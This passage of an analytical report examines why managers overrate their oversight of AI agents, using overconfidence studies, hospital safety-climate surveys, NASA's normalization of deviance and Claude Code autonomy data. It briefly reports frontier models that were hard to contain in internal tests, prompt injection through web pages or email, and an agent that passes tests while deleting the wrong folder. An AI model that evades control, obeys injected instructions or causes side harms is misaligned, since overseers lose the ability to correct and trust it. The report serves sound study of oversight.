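The effect of a miss also faded over time. Executives widened their intervals by about 3 points after a miss at their first response, but the effect had disappeared by the ninth. Those whose first few intervals were narrowest most needed to adjust, but they widened them by only 0.3 points after a miss, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Those who started with the widest intervals added 7.4 points.

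Boutros and colleagues show that a rational learner with very firm beliefs would produce roughly this pattern. Someone convinced that returns vary little will treat a year of extreme returns as a fluke and barely revise that belief, which grows firmer with each year of experience. Boutros and colleagues don't argue that executives actually calculate this way, but the reasoning extends easily to a manager who is sure that the refund review works. After a wrong refund of $3,000 gets through, the manager can blame one tired reviewer and leave the 95% unchanged.

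Some professionals do much better. Boutros and colleagues cite a 1977 study by Murphy and Winkler, who found that weather forecasters were well calibrated and suggested that frequent feedback on their predictions was the reason. Their finding is the main argument for training managers by scoring their predictions.

### The illusion of control

In 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer named the illusion of control, the belief that one has more influence over an outcome than one really does. Monson, James and Newall describe one of Langer's experiments, in which people were less willing to give up lottery tickets they had picked themselves, although picking a ticket doesn't change its odds of winning. A manager who chose the $500 threshold and wrote the refund policy might similarly overestimate their influence over what the agent does.

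The lottery experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that people may keep a ticket they chose only to avoid the regret of giving away a winner, not because they think it is more likely to win. *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, cites a 1995 paper by Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber, who tried to reproduce Langer's finding and a related one in four experiments and failed in all four. A coin-toss study by Langer and Jane Roth has replicated better. It found that people who happened to win early rated their ability to predict the tosses more highly. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication, with a smaller effect than expected, and one with mixed results.

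Games of pure chance also can't show whether people underestimate their control, because players have none to underestimate. Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore (2011) therefore varied how much control people had. Collins (2016) summarizes their work in *The illusion of the illusion of control*. Participants clicked a mouse to change the color of a screen, and the click worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. People with little or no control overestimated it, those whose clicks worked 85% of the time underestimated it, and those with complete control judged it accurately.

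These data call for caution because Gino handled all the data files for this paper, according to an April 2024 statement by Moore on Many Co-Authors, a site that records who collected and held the data for papers written with Gino. Moore's entry there says that he never had access to the raw data. He also reports a direct replication of Study 2, one of the paper's three studies, whose results "largely replicate" the original. Moore co-wrote the original paper, so the replication is not independent, but he has made its preregistered plan, materials, data and code available. Moore and Healy also cite supporting studies from 1965 and 1979, decades before Gino's work, in which people with a lot of control underestimated it.

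Whether managers overestimate or underestimate their control therefore depends on how much they have, as the formula for incomplete information would predict. A company whose refund review catches 30% of wrong refunds will probably overrate it, while one whose review catches 97% may underrate it and pay for a second layer of checks it doesn't need. On average, organizations will overestimate their control over agents only if their checks are worse than managers expect such checks to be. The inspectors' reports suggest that they often are, at least for keeping lists of AI systems and managing access.

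Some evidence about agents shares the weakness of the lottery experiments. Auditors checking the IRS inventory for gaps could find that it was complete, as the policy required, or that it fell short, but not that the agency had done better than its policy promised. To detect managers who underestimate their control, researchers would have to ask for estimates below 100% and then test both effective and ineffective checks.

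### How confidence brings status

Even if most people judged their own ability accurately, those who reach senior posts might not. Anderson and Brion (2010), in *Overconfidence and the Attainment of Status in Groups*, tested whether overconfident people gain more status than people who judge themselves accurately. They had 104 students guess strangers' personality traits from photographs and estimate how well they had done compared with other students. The students then did the same task in pairs and privately rated their partners. For every percentile by which people overrated themselves, their partners rated them about a third of a percentile higher in competence. Partners also rated overconfident students somewhat higher for respect, influence and leadership.

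A correlation like that could have other causes, so Anderson and Brion induced overconfidence in a second experiment with 80 students. Halfway through the solo task, they told a randomly chosen half of them that they had answered 37 of 50 items correctly, far more than anyone in the first experiment had. The others heard their true scores, which averaged about 9. Each misled student then worked with an accurately informed one, and an experimenter in the room made sure they did not share their scores. On a seven-point scale, partners rated the misled students' status at 4.74 on average, compared with 4.10 for the others, partly because they thought the misled students were more competent. More able partners were apparently no better at recognizing the overconfidence, though a modest difference would have been easy to miss with 40 pairs.

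In a third study, Anderson and Brion also found the effect in student project teams that had worked together for 15 weeks, so it was not limited to first impressions. *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (2012) later reported six studies, three of which found that overconfident people had higher status in both short-lived and longer-lasting groups.

In experiments that Kennedy and colleagues published in 2013, overconfident people still had higher status even after their group members received clear, objective information that they were less competent than they had seemed. If companies behave similarly, a failed test of the refund review might lower the board's opinion of the review but not of the manager who vouched for it.

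These experiments measured how students rated each other, but a promotion committee has more information and more at stake. Companies also dismiss people. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Goel and Thakor (2008) that overconfident managers take large risks and so tend to end up either at the top or out of a job, while more cautious managers stay in middle positions. If this is right, a company's leaders would include many overconfident people who had been lucky.

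Suppose two people at the retailer are competing to run the agent program. One tells the board that the review catches 95% of wrong refunds. The other says the rate is somewhere between 50% and 90% and that nobody has tested it. If the true rate is 66%, the second candidate is right, but the experiments suggest that the board may well find the first more competent. If the board then chooses the first, its information about the agent will come from the person with the less accurate belief.

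### From forecasts to agents

Supervising software differs from forecasting the stock market in ways that could make managers either better or worse calibrated. A manager can redesign the refund review, and the company could measure its current catch rate next week, whereas a finance chief can neither influence the S&P 500 nor look up next year's return. The mouse-click experiment is closer to the manager's position than the lottery or the market is, because managers have partial control over an agent, although the experiment's participants saw at once whether each click had worked.

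Managers could get feedback on agents much faster than finance chiefs get it on their forecasts. Ten years of quarterly forecasts yield 40 outcomes. A retailer that had an expert recheck 40 refunds every week would give its manager that many in one week. Evidence from weather forecasters suggests that a manager who made predictions and saw them scored that often might become well calibrated fairly soon, at least until the company changed the agent or the policy.

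Without such rechecks, the company misses many of the review's failures, so the review looks more effective than it is. Suppose 100 wrong refunds above $500 arise in a year and the review stops 66 of them. Most of the other 34 never come to light, since customers who receive too much money have little reason to complain. If the company hears about four, its records show 70 wrong refunds, of which the review caught 66, or 94%. Those records appear to confirm the manager's belief that the review catches 95%. Finance chiefs at least saw the true return every year, including the returns they had failed to anticipate.

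Of the three forms, overprecision seems most likely to carry over. It appears in students, American finance chiefs and Japanese chief executives, and Moore and Healy found that it persists where the other errors reverse. Overestimation is less certain, but it should be common where checks are weak and untested, and rare where they are strong. Managers could also rank their control either above or below that of competitors. If they find agents hard to control, they may overrate their own checks and still suspect that competitors have better ones.

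None of these experiments and forecasting studies asked managers about AI systems, so applying their findings to managers of AI agents relies on analogy. A direct study would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask a manager for an 80% range for the catch rate of each of ten checks, then test the checks and count how many results fell within the ranges. A well-calibrated manager would average eight. If the ten results were independent, that manager would have less than a 1% chance of scoring four or fewer. Someone with the finance chiefs' hit rate would score about four. Researchers would also need to record how wide the ranges were, because a manager who always answered "between 0% and 100%" would score ten without knowing anything about the checks.

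## Why senior managers see fewer problems than front-line staff

A director who never tests the refund review has to rely on other people's reports. The reviewers know whether customers' photos load, how long the queue gets and what happens at the end of a shift, but much of this may never reach the person who signs the assurance. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much of this information gets lost at companies that run AI agents. But researchers have spent decades asking staff at different levels of hospitals and factories the same questions about safety and comparing their answers.

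### How a safety climate survey works

Safety climate is employees' shared view of how much their organization values safety in practice. In 1980, the psychologist Dov Zohar published a 40-item questionnaire to measure safety climate, which he tried in 20 industrial organizations in Israel. Employees of the same company tended to give similar answers, and inspectors tended to judge safety programs more effective at companies with higher scores. The score depended most on what workers thought of management's attitude to safety and how relevant they thought safety was to production.

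*A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) describes a later version of the questionnaire, given to 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 manufacturing plants. Workers rated statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). Sixteen statements were about top management, such as whether it reacts quickly when told about hazards, and another sixteen were about the worker's direct supervisor. The researchers averaged the answers about top management across each plant and the answers about supervisors across each work group, because each group had a different supervisor.

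A group average describes a shared view only if the members agree, so Zohar and Luria also measured agreement within each group. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement, the median work group scored 0.80. Over the next three months, observers visited each group seven times at random and recorded how much of the behavior they saw was safe, while a senior inspector audited each plant's control of hazards. Groups' average answers correlated with safe behavior at 0.38, and plants' average answers correlated with the audits at 0.46. Squaring these correlations shows that the answers account for about 14% of the variation in behavior and 21% of the variation in audit results. The answers are therefore informative, but not nearly enough to replace an inspection.

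Hospital researchers often use a different score, the *percent problematic response*:

PPR = answers that suggest a poor safety climate ÷ all answers × 100

An answer is problematic if the respondent disagrees with a favorable statement or agrees with an unfavorable one. Neutral answers don't count, which can make the rate of problematic answers much lower. In *Survey on patient safety climate in public hospitals in China*, Zhou, Bundorf and colleagues (2015) found that 15% of answers in six Shanghai hospitals were problematic, or 26% if neutral answers were included.

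The PPR reveals problems reported by a minority, which an average would hide. Suppose 18 of the retailer's 20 reviewers strongly agree that they have time to check each refund, and two strongly disagree. The average is 4.6 out of 5, which looks excellent, but the PPR is 10%. If those two are the only reviewers on the night shift, nobody may be checking refunds properly at night.

### How large the difference is

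*Patient Safety Climate in US Hospitals* (Singer, Falwell and colleagues, 2008) compared answers from 18,361 managers and staff at 92 hospitals. The share of problematic answers was 4.8 percentage points higher among front-line workers than among senior managers, or 1.4 times as high. Among supervisors, it was 3.1 points higher than among senior managers.

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body that helped fund the study, gives more detail in *Perception of patient safety climate in hospitals varies by management level*:

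| Percent problematic response | Senior managers | Front-line staff | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, all professions | 12.4% | 17.6% | 5.2 |
| All questions, nurses | 11.5% | 19.1% | 7.6 |
| All questions, physicians | 16.1% | 17.0% | 0.9 |
| Safety norms on the unit | 5.5% | 10.3% | 4.8 |
| Fear of blame or punishment | 18.8% | 33.8% | 15.0 |

The overall difference here is 5.2 points, presumably because the 4.8 comes from the researchers' statistical models. Either figure is modest and means that front-line workers each gave about two more problematic answers than senior managers did on a 38-question survey. The share of people who reported encountering unsafe care, 30% overall, varied little by level, so senior managers at these hospitals knew about it roughly as often as their staff did. The difference was much wider on fear of blame, which senior managers were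 either much less aware of or felt less themselves.

Hospitals with the widest differences between senior managers' and front-line staff's answers also tended to have the worst safety climates. Arithmetic alone could produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that out-of-touch managers make hospitals less safe. Front-line staff greatly outnumber senior managers, so their answers largely determine a hospital's overall score. Suppose managers at two hospitals both have a PPR of 12%, while front-line staff have 14% at one and 25% at the other. The second hospital will have both the wider difference and the worse climate, even if its managers answered no differently from managers elsewhere.

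Most other studies find a difference in the same direction, but its size varies. AHRQ's *Veterans Administration hospitals have a generally positive safety climate* reports that senior managers at 30 hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs had a PPR of 9.8%, compared with 18.3% for everyone else. That difference is wider than in the 92 hospitals, although it was statistically significant on only 5 of 11 scales. *Safety Climate in Nursing Homes* (Quach, Kazis and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 56 of the department's nursing homes. Senior managers there gave ratings a third to a half of a standard deviation higher for co-workers' interactions over safety and for the home as a whole. Only 26% of those surveyed replied, so the true difference would be smaller if discontented care staff were especially keen to answer, or larger if they were afraid to.

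Glarcher, Kaiser and colleagues (2022) surveyed 713 nurses and midwives in Austria for *Safety climate in hospitals* and found that holding a managerial position made a significant but small difference. *Safety Climate and Occupational Injuries in the Iron and Steel Industries* reports that managers and supervisors in Tanzanian steel plants rated four aspects of safety climate, including trust in the safety systems, higher than workers did.

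*Patient Safety Climate* (Nelson, Stone and colleagues, 2011), a Californian study, found a partial reversal. It compared infection preventionists, who run a hospital's day-to-day infection control, with quality directors, who report to senior leadership or belong to it. The researchers expected the preventionists to be more critical, but the preventionists rated senior managers' engagement with safety higher, at 21.4 points out of 25 against 20.4. The survey method probably doesn't explain this, because the quality directors answered by telephone and the preventionists online, and people tend to give more favorable answers by telephone. On a second scale, about leadership on safety and infections, the quality directors gave higher ratings on four of the five items, but the totals did not differ significantly. Both groups are specialists some way from the bedside, so the study is weak evidence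 about front-line staff, but it suggests that people's view of management depends on their job and the exact question as well as their rank.

### Whose answers predict harm

A difference in perception doesn't show which group is right or how large either group's error is. The retailer's managers might believe that the refund review catches 95% of wrong refunds, while its reviewers believe it catches 70%. The reviewers would be nearly right if a test found that the review catches 66%, but the managers would be closer if the test found 90%.

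Both groups can also be right. A senior manager who doesn't fear punishment for a mistake and a nurse who does may each be describing their own position accurately. A nurse may know one ward well while a manager knows a little about twenty. Staff may also hold their hospital to a higher standard than managers do, and so rate the same conditions lower.

Comparing each group's answers with something outside the survey is therefore more informative. *Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals* (Singer, Lin and colleagues, 2009) did this at 91 hospitals, using a composite of patient safety indicators from Medicare records. The indicators cover events such as bed sores, bleeding after surgery and infections caught in the hospital. Patients had a lower risk of these events where front-line staff reported a better safety climate, but senior managers' answers did not predict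 the risk.

*Perceptions of Hospital Safety Climate and Incidence of Readmission* (Hansen, Williams and Singer, 2011) compared staff members' answers about safety at 67 hospitals with how many patients were readmitted within 30 days. Front-line staff's answers were related to readmissions after heart attacks and heart failure, but senior managers' answers overall were not. For pneumonia, there was no clear relationship for the staff as a whole or for any group.

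These results are weaker than they look, because a significant relationship for one group and none for the other doesn't establish that the two relationships differ. For heart failure, a front-line PPR ten points higher was associated with a readmission rate about 1.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.9. For senior managers the estimate was 0.6 points, with an interval from just below zero to 1.4, so the two intervals overlap a good deal. Hospitals also have few senior managers, and in some of the 67 hospitals only six replied. An average of so few opinions is noisy, which weakens a correlation even when the opinions are sound.

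The broader evidence that safety climate predicts harm is also mixed. Lyon (2007), in *The Missing Link*, tested a national sample of hospitals and found that neither the level of safety climate nor agreement about it predicted caregiver injuries or patients' outcomes after surgery. Kines and colleagues (2011) note that earlier researchers had largely failed to agree on which dimensions safety climate surveys measure.

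Even with a strong correlation, the 91-hospital study couldn't show that 17.6% is the true rate of problems and 12.4% an underestimate. If front-line staff at every hospital exaggerated problems by the same ten points, their answers would still rank hospitals correctly. The study does give a reason to ask front-line staff which hospitals, wards or shifts are riskiest.

### How problems get lost on the way up

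If managers do miss problems, distance from the work is probably one reason. In the 92 hospitals, physicians who had become senior managers answered almost like other physicians, while nurses who had become senior managers answered far more positively than other nurses. The researchers suggest that most physician-managers keep treating patients, whereas other senior managers usually stop bedside work when promoted. Physician-managers may also differ in other ways, since people weren't assigned to these careers at random, but the pattern suggests that seniority alone doesn't produce the difference. At the retailer, a head of operations who still reviewed refunds one morning a week would at least know that the photos don't load.

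Everyone else in senior management learns about the photos from a report, and reports lose detail even when everyone is honest. A reviewer might tell the team leader, "I can't open the pictures, so I approve anything that looks normal." The team leader then writes that reviewers have "some issues with the tool". The monthly summary for the directors has space for only one figure about the review, the share of refunds with a recorded click, which is 94%. If each of three levels passes on 70% of the problems it hears about, only about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) reach the top. Boards are a step further away, and APRA found that some rely on vendors' presentations for their view of AI.

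People also soften bad news on purpose. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reviews several older studies in which subordinates played down negative information when reporting to superiors. The evidence is inconsistent, but employees seem most likely to do this when they want promotion or don't trust their supervisor. A team leader who hopes to run the agent program would have a reason to leave the photos out.

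Some problems never enter a report because the people who notice them keep quiet. Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries, and 34 of them (85%) had at some point felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought was important. About a third of the sample had kept quiet about problems with the organization's processes or performance, such as gaps in how a team did its research. Slightly more had kept quiet about a colleague's or boss's competence.

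Their reasons overlapped, and retaliation was not the most common:

| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Being seen as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| Damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
| Harming or embarrassing someone else | 20% |

The 85% is a poor guide to how common silence is. The interviewees were part-time business students at one university in a large city, they volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors, and a single occasion in their current job was enough to count. Their reasons are more useful, because they suggest that much of the silence would continue even after a promise not to punish anyone. A reviewer who has reported the broken photos twice without getting a reply may stop reporting them without being afraid of anyone. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't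 Speak Up* describes a later laboratory experiment and two surveys by Morrison, See and Pan, which found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role.

Silence also spreads among colleagues. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Several had learned to be careful by watching what happened to somebody else. A problem can therefore be common knowledge among staff but unknown to their manager, who may take the silence of twenty people as twenty independent signs that all is well.

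Staff who expect blame may also hide problems in surveys. In Shanghai, 79% of the answers about fear of blame were problematic, but only about 6% of those about senior leadership were. Employees may have sincerely thought well of leaders who punish mistakes, or they may have been careful about what they wrote. To guard against such caution, Zohar and Luria had workers answer anonymously, collected the forms on the spot, and gave managers no way of knowing who had taken part. Workers were still so reluctant to answer negatively worded statements about their supervisors that the researchers left those statements out.

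Finally, managers may miss problems because they ask whether procedures exist, not whether supervisors enforce them. Zohar and Luria distinguish the policies a company declares from those it enacts. In their example, a supervisor tells workers to disregard certain safety procedures whenever production falls behind schedule. A manager who asks about those procedures will correctly hear that they are in place, but workers judge what the company wants by what supervisors do when safety and speed conflict. In the 36 plants, ratings of top management correlated at only 0.41 with ratings of supervisors, and a group's safe behavior depended on top management only through the group's own climate.

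If the retailer's director asks whether staff review every refund above $500, the answer will be that policy requires it. The director would learn what reviewers actually do by asking one of them what happens when forty prompts are waiting at five o'clock. None of these studies tested whether managers miss problems because of the questions they choose, so there is less evidence for this explanation than for distance or silence.

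### The disputes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 24, 2026) that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

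The report suggests, but doesn't establish, that staff see dangers that managers miss. It refers to "many" employees without giving the total number, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. The companies didn't deny the problem in their replies. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Senior managers may share much of their employees' concern but disagree with them about what to do. The employees were also judging unreleased models, so their doubts are weak evidence of how well customers control agents they have already deployed.

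The other dispute is more directly relevant to why staff stay silent. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement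 about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the investigation's evidence, but the effect on colleagues doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Even if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI had good reason to enforce, other employees could still conclude that raising concerns is risky, since people learn what is safe to say partly by watching what happens to others. Or they could decide that the case was about confidential information and go on speaking as before. The letter records a fear held by three people with a stake in the dispute. The public record has no data on whether OpenAI's remaining staff now raise fewer concerns.

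A safety climate survey could supply some evidence, but no AI company appears to have published one that compares senior managers with other staff. Such a survey would ask executives, safety researchers and engineers whether they agreed with the same statements, for example "I can report that a monitor missed something without being blamed." An outside body would need to collect the answers, because a company with a dozen senior managers could easily work out who wrote what. One company can't repeat the 91-hospital comparison, but it could compare teams, as Zohar and Luria compared work groups. If engineers' answers predicted which teams' checks failed a planted test and executives' answers did not, the company would know to trust the engineers' account of its oversight. A single survey taken now would not show what the dismissals had changed, because that would require answers from before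 October.

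## How repeated success lowers the standard of oversight

Organizations sometimes fail to fix problems that everyone who needs to know about them already knows about. NASA engineers and managers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets before Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. They reported the damage, analyzed it and discussed it before launches, and each time they decided to fly. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this the *normalization of deviance*, in which a group gradually comes to accept departures from its original standard.

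The retailer could lose control of its refund agent in the same way. After a quarter without complaints, a manager raises the threshold for review from $500 to $750. After another, the manager raises it to $1,000. Each increase looks small compared with the previous threshold, and nobody asks why the company originally chose $500.

### How O-ring damage became acceptable

O-rings are rubber seals that keep hot gas from escaping through the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The designers did not expect gas to erode them, so engineers treated the first eroded ring as a sign of danger. They analyzed the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. The shuttle flew again and returned safely. When engineers next found erosion, they compared it with the amount they had already accepted, although any erosion was a fault under the original design.

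In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) reports finding this sequence in the records of launch after launch. The first decision to accept the damage set a numerical standard, and the safe flight that followed turned it into a precedent. The warnings were also hard to interpret at the time. Several undamaged flights might follow a damaged one, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Engineers attributed some of the damage to circumstances unlikely to recur, and once damage was frequent, it no longer stood out.

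Vaughan's central claim, which popular retellings often omit, is that these people were following NASA's rules. She had been looking for a case of misconduct and chose Challenger because the presidential commission that investigated the accident reported rule violations. When she checked the three most controversial ones against NASA's procedures, she found that all three complied. In 1985, for example, managers responded to extensive O-ring damage by placing a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the project manager then waived it before every remaining flight that year. A launch constraint required an extra review, not a halt to flights, and a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after that review. Commission members mistakenly thought the manager had ignored a ban on flying.

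The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" in the engineering charts for the boosters. Vaughan found them in the charts for other shuttle parts too. A procedure written before the first launch required engineers to decide whether the risks remaining after all their precautions were acceptable, so the phrase meant that they had followed the procedure.

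An auditor who checked only whether staff followed procedure would therefore have found little wrong. The same would be true at the retailer if a manager authorized to change the threshold had approved each increase.

Besides the safe flights, NASA's tight budget and demanding launch schedule influenced what its staff worried about. One manager told Vaughan that parachute problems took up far more of his day than the O-rings, because a booster sank if its parachutes failed and was expensive to lose, whereas eroded O-rings cost little. Reviews also became less detailed at each higher level, as in the retailer's monthly summary. Engineers at the lowest level argued for a day over thick packages of charts, while the top level got two pages and ten minutes.

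The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers, their own managers overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

Vaughan's account draws on a very large record, including more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, and most of the participants who read her draft offered only minor corrections. But Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had objected most strongly to the launch, was angry. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He had a point, since an explanation in which everyone conforms does not easily account for the engineers who objected that night or the managers who could have listened to them. Challenger is also a single case, famous because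 it ended in disaster. More than 700 other shuttle parts were in the same category for the consequences of failure as the part that failed, and shuttles routinely flew with known flaws. The case therefore illustrates how a standard can slip, but it can't be used to estimate how often that leads to harm.

### The same pattern before Columbia

In 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke apart as it returned to Earth, and its crew of seven died. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen off the external fuel tank and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA had come to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted O-ring erosion. Neither was expected in the original design. In both cases, engineers judged the first incident tolerable and then counted later ones as evidence that the shuttle was behaving as expected. The Board compared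 their range of past experience to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to fit larger and larger departures from the design.

NASA had recorded each earlier loss of foam from one part of the tank as an "in-flight anomaly". When a large piece came off the same part in October 2002 and damaged a booster, managers gave the event a lower classification. They set a deadline for corrective action, then moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also reports that, during the Challenger inquiry, the shuttle program's manager cited a contractor's concerns about foam to illustrate how well the program managed risk.

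Before both accidents, engineers who raised last-minute concerns had to show that it was unsafe to fly, a reversal of the usual requirement to show that it was safe. Columbia's engineers wanted images of the damaged area. Managers asked them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the images, although only the images could have shown whether the strike was dangerous. A reviewer who wanted to restore the retailer's $500 threshold would be in a similar position. They would likely be asked which wrong refunds the higher threshold has let through, and nobody knows because nobody has reviewed those refunds.

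The Board's agreement with Vaughan does not independently confirm her theory, because she worked for the Board as a consultant and staff researcher and wrote a chapter of its report, as she explains in *NASA Revisited*. The lower status and the postponed deadline, however, are matters of record regardless of the theory. The Board also found limits to the pattern. When NASA discovered faulty wiring or cracked parts that could clearly destroy a shuttle, it stopped launching, sometimes for months. The problems it came to accept were frequent, ambiguous and cheap to repair after each flight.

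### How a lucky outcome changes the verdict

At NASA, good luck, tight budgets and schedule pressure were all present at once, so the case studies can't isolate the effect of luck. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), isolated it in experiments. Participants, who included NASA staff as well as students, read about a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the manager nearly as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

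In another task, participants had to decide whether to keep driving a Mars rover when a storm might damage it. Those who learned that earlier rovers had gone through such storms undamaged were more willing to keep driving, even though everyone had the same risk figures.

Rating a fictional manager carries no consequences, and a real review board would have more information and more time. But the decisions were identical, so only the outcome can explain the difference in ratings. People can take a near miss as a sign that the system almost failed or that it held up. These participants leaned toward the second view, and that tendency is one reason airlines and hospitals have special systems for reporting near misses. If the retailer's agent sends $9,000 to a closed account and the bank returns it, the managers may well conclude that their payment process is sound.

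### What a clean record can show

Suppose that an agent causes harm in a share p of its runs and that the runs are independent of each other. The chance of seeing no harm in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record can't reveal p, but it does make high values implausible, because they would probably have produced some harm by now. The usual cut-off is a 5% chance, so the highest plausible value is the one that satisfies

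(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper limit is

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 runs without harm, the true rate of harm could be anywhere from zero to about 0.03%, or three harms per 10,000 runs.

This assumes that someone would notice every harm. If people notice only a share d, a clean record limits the rate of *noticed* harm, which is p × d. The limit on harm itself is then

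p ≈ 3/(nd)

If people notice 5% of harms, the limit for 10,000 runs rises to 0.6%, or 60 harms. The retailer in an earlier example heard about four of the 34 wrong refunds its reviewers missed, so d, the share of harms noticed, was about 12%.

| Clean record | Share of harms noticed | 95% upper limit on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last | 100% | about 12% |
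| 87 shuttle missions between the two accidents | 100% | 3.4% |
| 10,000 agent runs | 100% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 agent runs | 12% | 0.26% |
| 10,000 agent runs | 5% | 0.6% |

The loss of a shuttle is obvious, so NASA's difficulty in judging the risk was the small number of flights. Plous reports in *Overconfidence* that NASA's official estimate before the Challenger disaster was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The 24 safe flights before the disaster were consistent with that estimate, but also with losing one shuttle in every eight or nine flights. To support the estimate from its flight record alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe launches, or one a day for more than 800 years. It lost two shuttles in the 113 flights through Columbia's last, a rate of 1.8%.

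Companies with AI agents can collect 10,000 runs in a week but may notice few of the harms, and the share they notice depends on their oversight. Suppose 0.2% of refunds are wrong, or about 20 in 10,000. If the company notices half of them, it will learn of about ten, and a clean record is almost impossible. If it cuts back its checks and notices only 5%, it will learn of about one on average, with a 37% chance of learning of none. Its record would then look better because its oversight got worse, and managers could take the apparent improvement as a reason to cut back further.

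The formula is also valid only if future runs resemble past ones. The shuttle's record came from launches in warmer weather, so it was a poor guide to a launch at 36°F. An agent's record is likewise a poor guide when the company changes the underlying model, expands into a new market or faces a determined attacker for the first time.

### Rehberger's warning about AI agents

Johann Rehberger, who wrote an essay applying Vaughan's idea to AI, is mainly concerned with attackers. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes the essay at length and endorses it. Rehberger argues that language models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads (prompt injection). Companies still let a model's output trigger consequential actions. These actions usually go well, so vendors and customers relax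 or skip human oversight because "it worked last time", and they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

If nobody has yet tried to attack an agent, even a million uneventful runs provide almost no evidence about what would happen if someone did.

The comparison with NASA is looser. Willison explains deviance as ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing standards, whereas Vaughan found that NASA's staff followed their protocols and analyzed each incident in detail. A company that skips oversight because nothing has gone wrong is more careless than NASA was. Normalization also requires an original standard to depart from, and some companies never had one. The EMA respondents who gave agents broad standing access may have done so from the first day, in which case their standard was always low.

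Oversight can also tighten. The growing caution in VentureBeat's surveys is weak evidence of a trend, but it suggests that failures visible to customers can push standards back up. To test Rehberger's argument, researchers need to know how people's oversight changes as they gain experience with an agent that mostly succeeds.

### What experienced users of Claude Code do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best data on this question. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asks users to approve each action by default, but they can turn on automatic approval for all actions. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

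Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

Rehberger's argument predicts the rise in auto-approval, but not obviously the rise in interruptions. Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they oversee the agent. Beginners check each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users' trust is justified, and good oversight depends on being able to intervene at the right moment.

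Other findings give this view some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that people who knew more about the task delegated more. A typical prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. By the strictest measure of success, which required evidence such as passing tests, 15% of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices were several times as likely to give up.

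But that study rated how well people understood a task, not how long they had used the agent. A programmer in their 750th session can still be a beginner in an unfamiliar language. An agent can also succeed at a task without being safe, for example by finishing a program that passes every test but deleting the wrong folder along the way. The researchers did not observe what happened to the work afterward.

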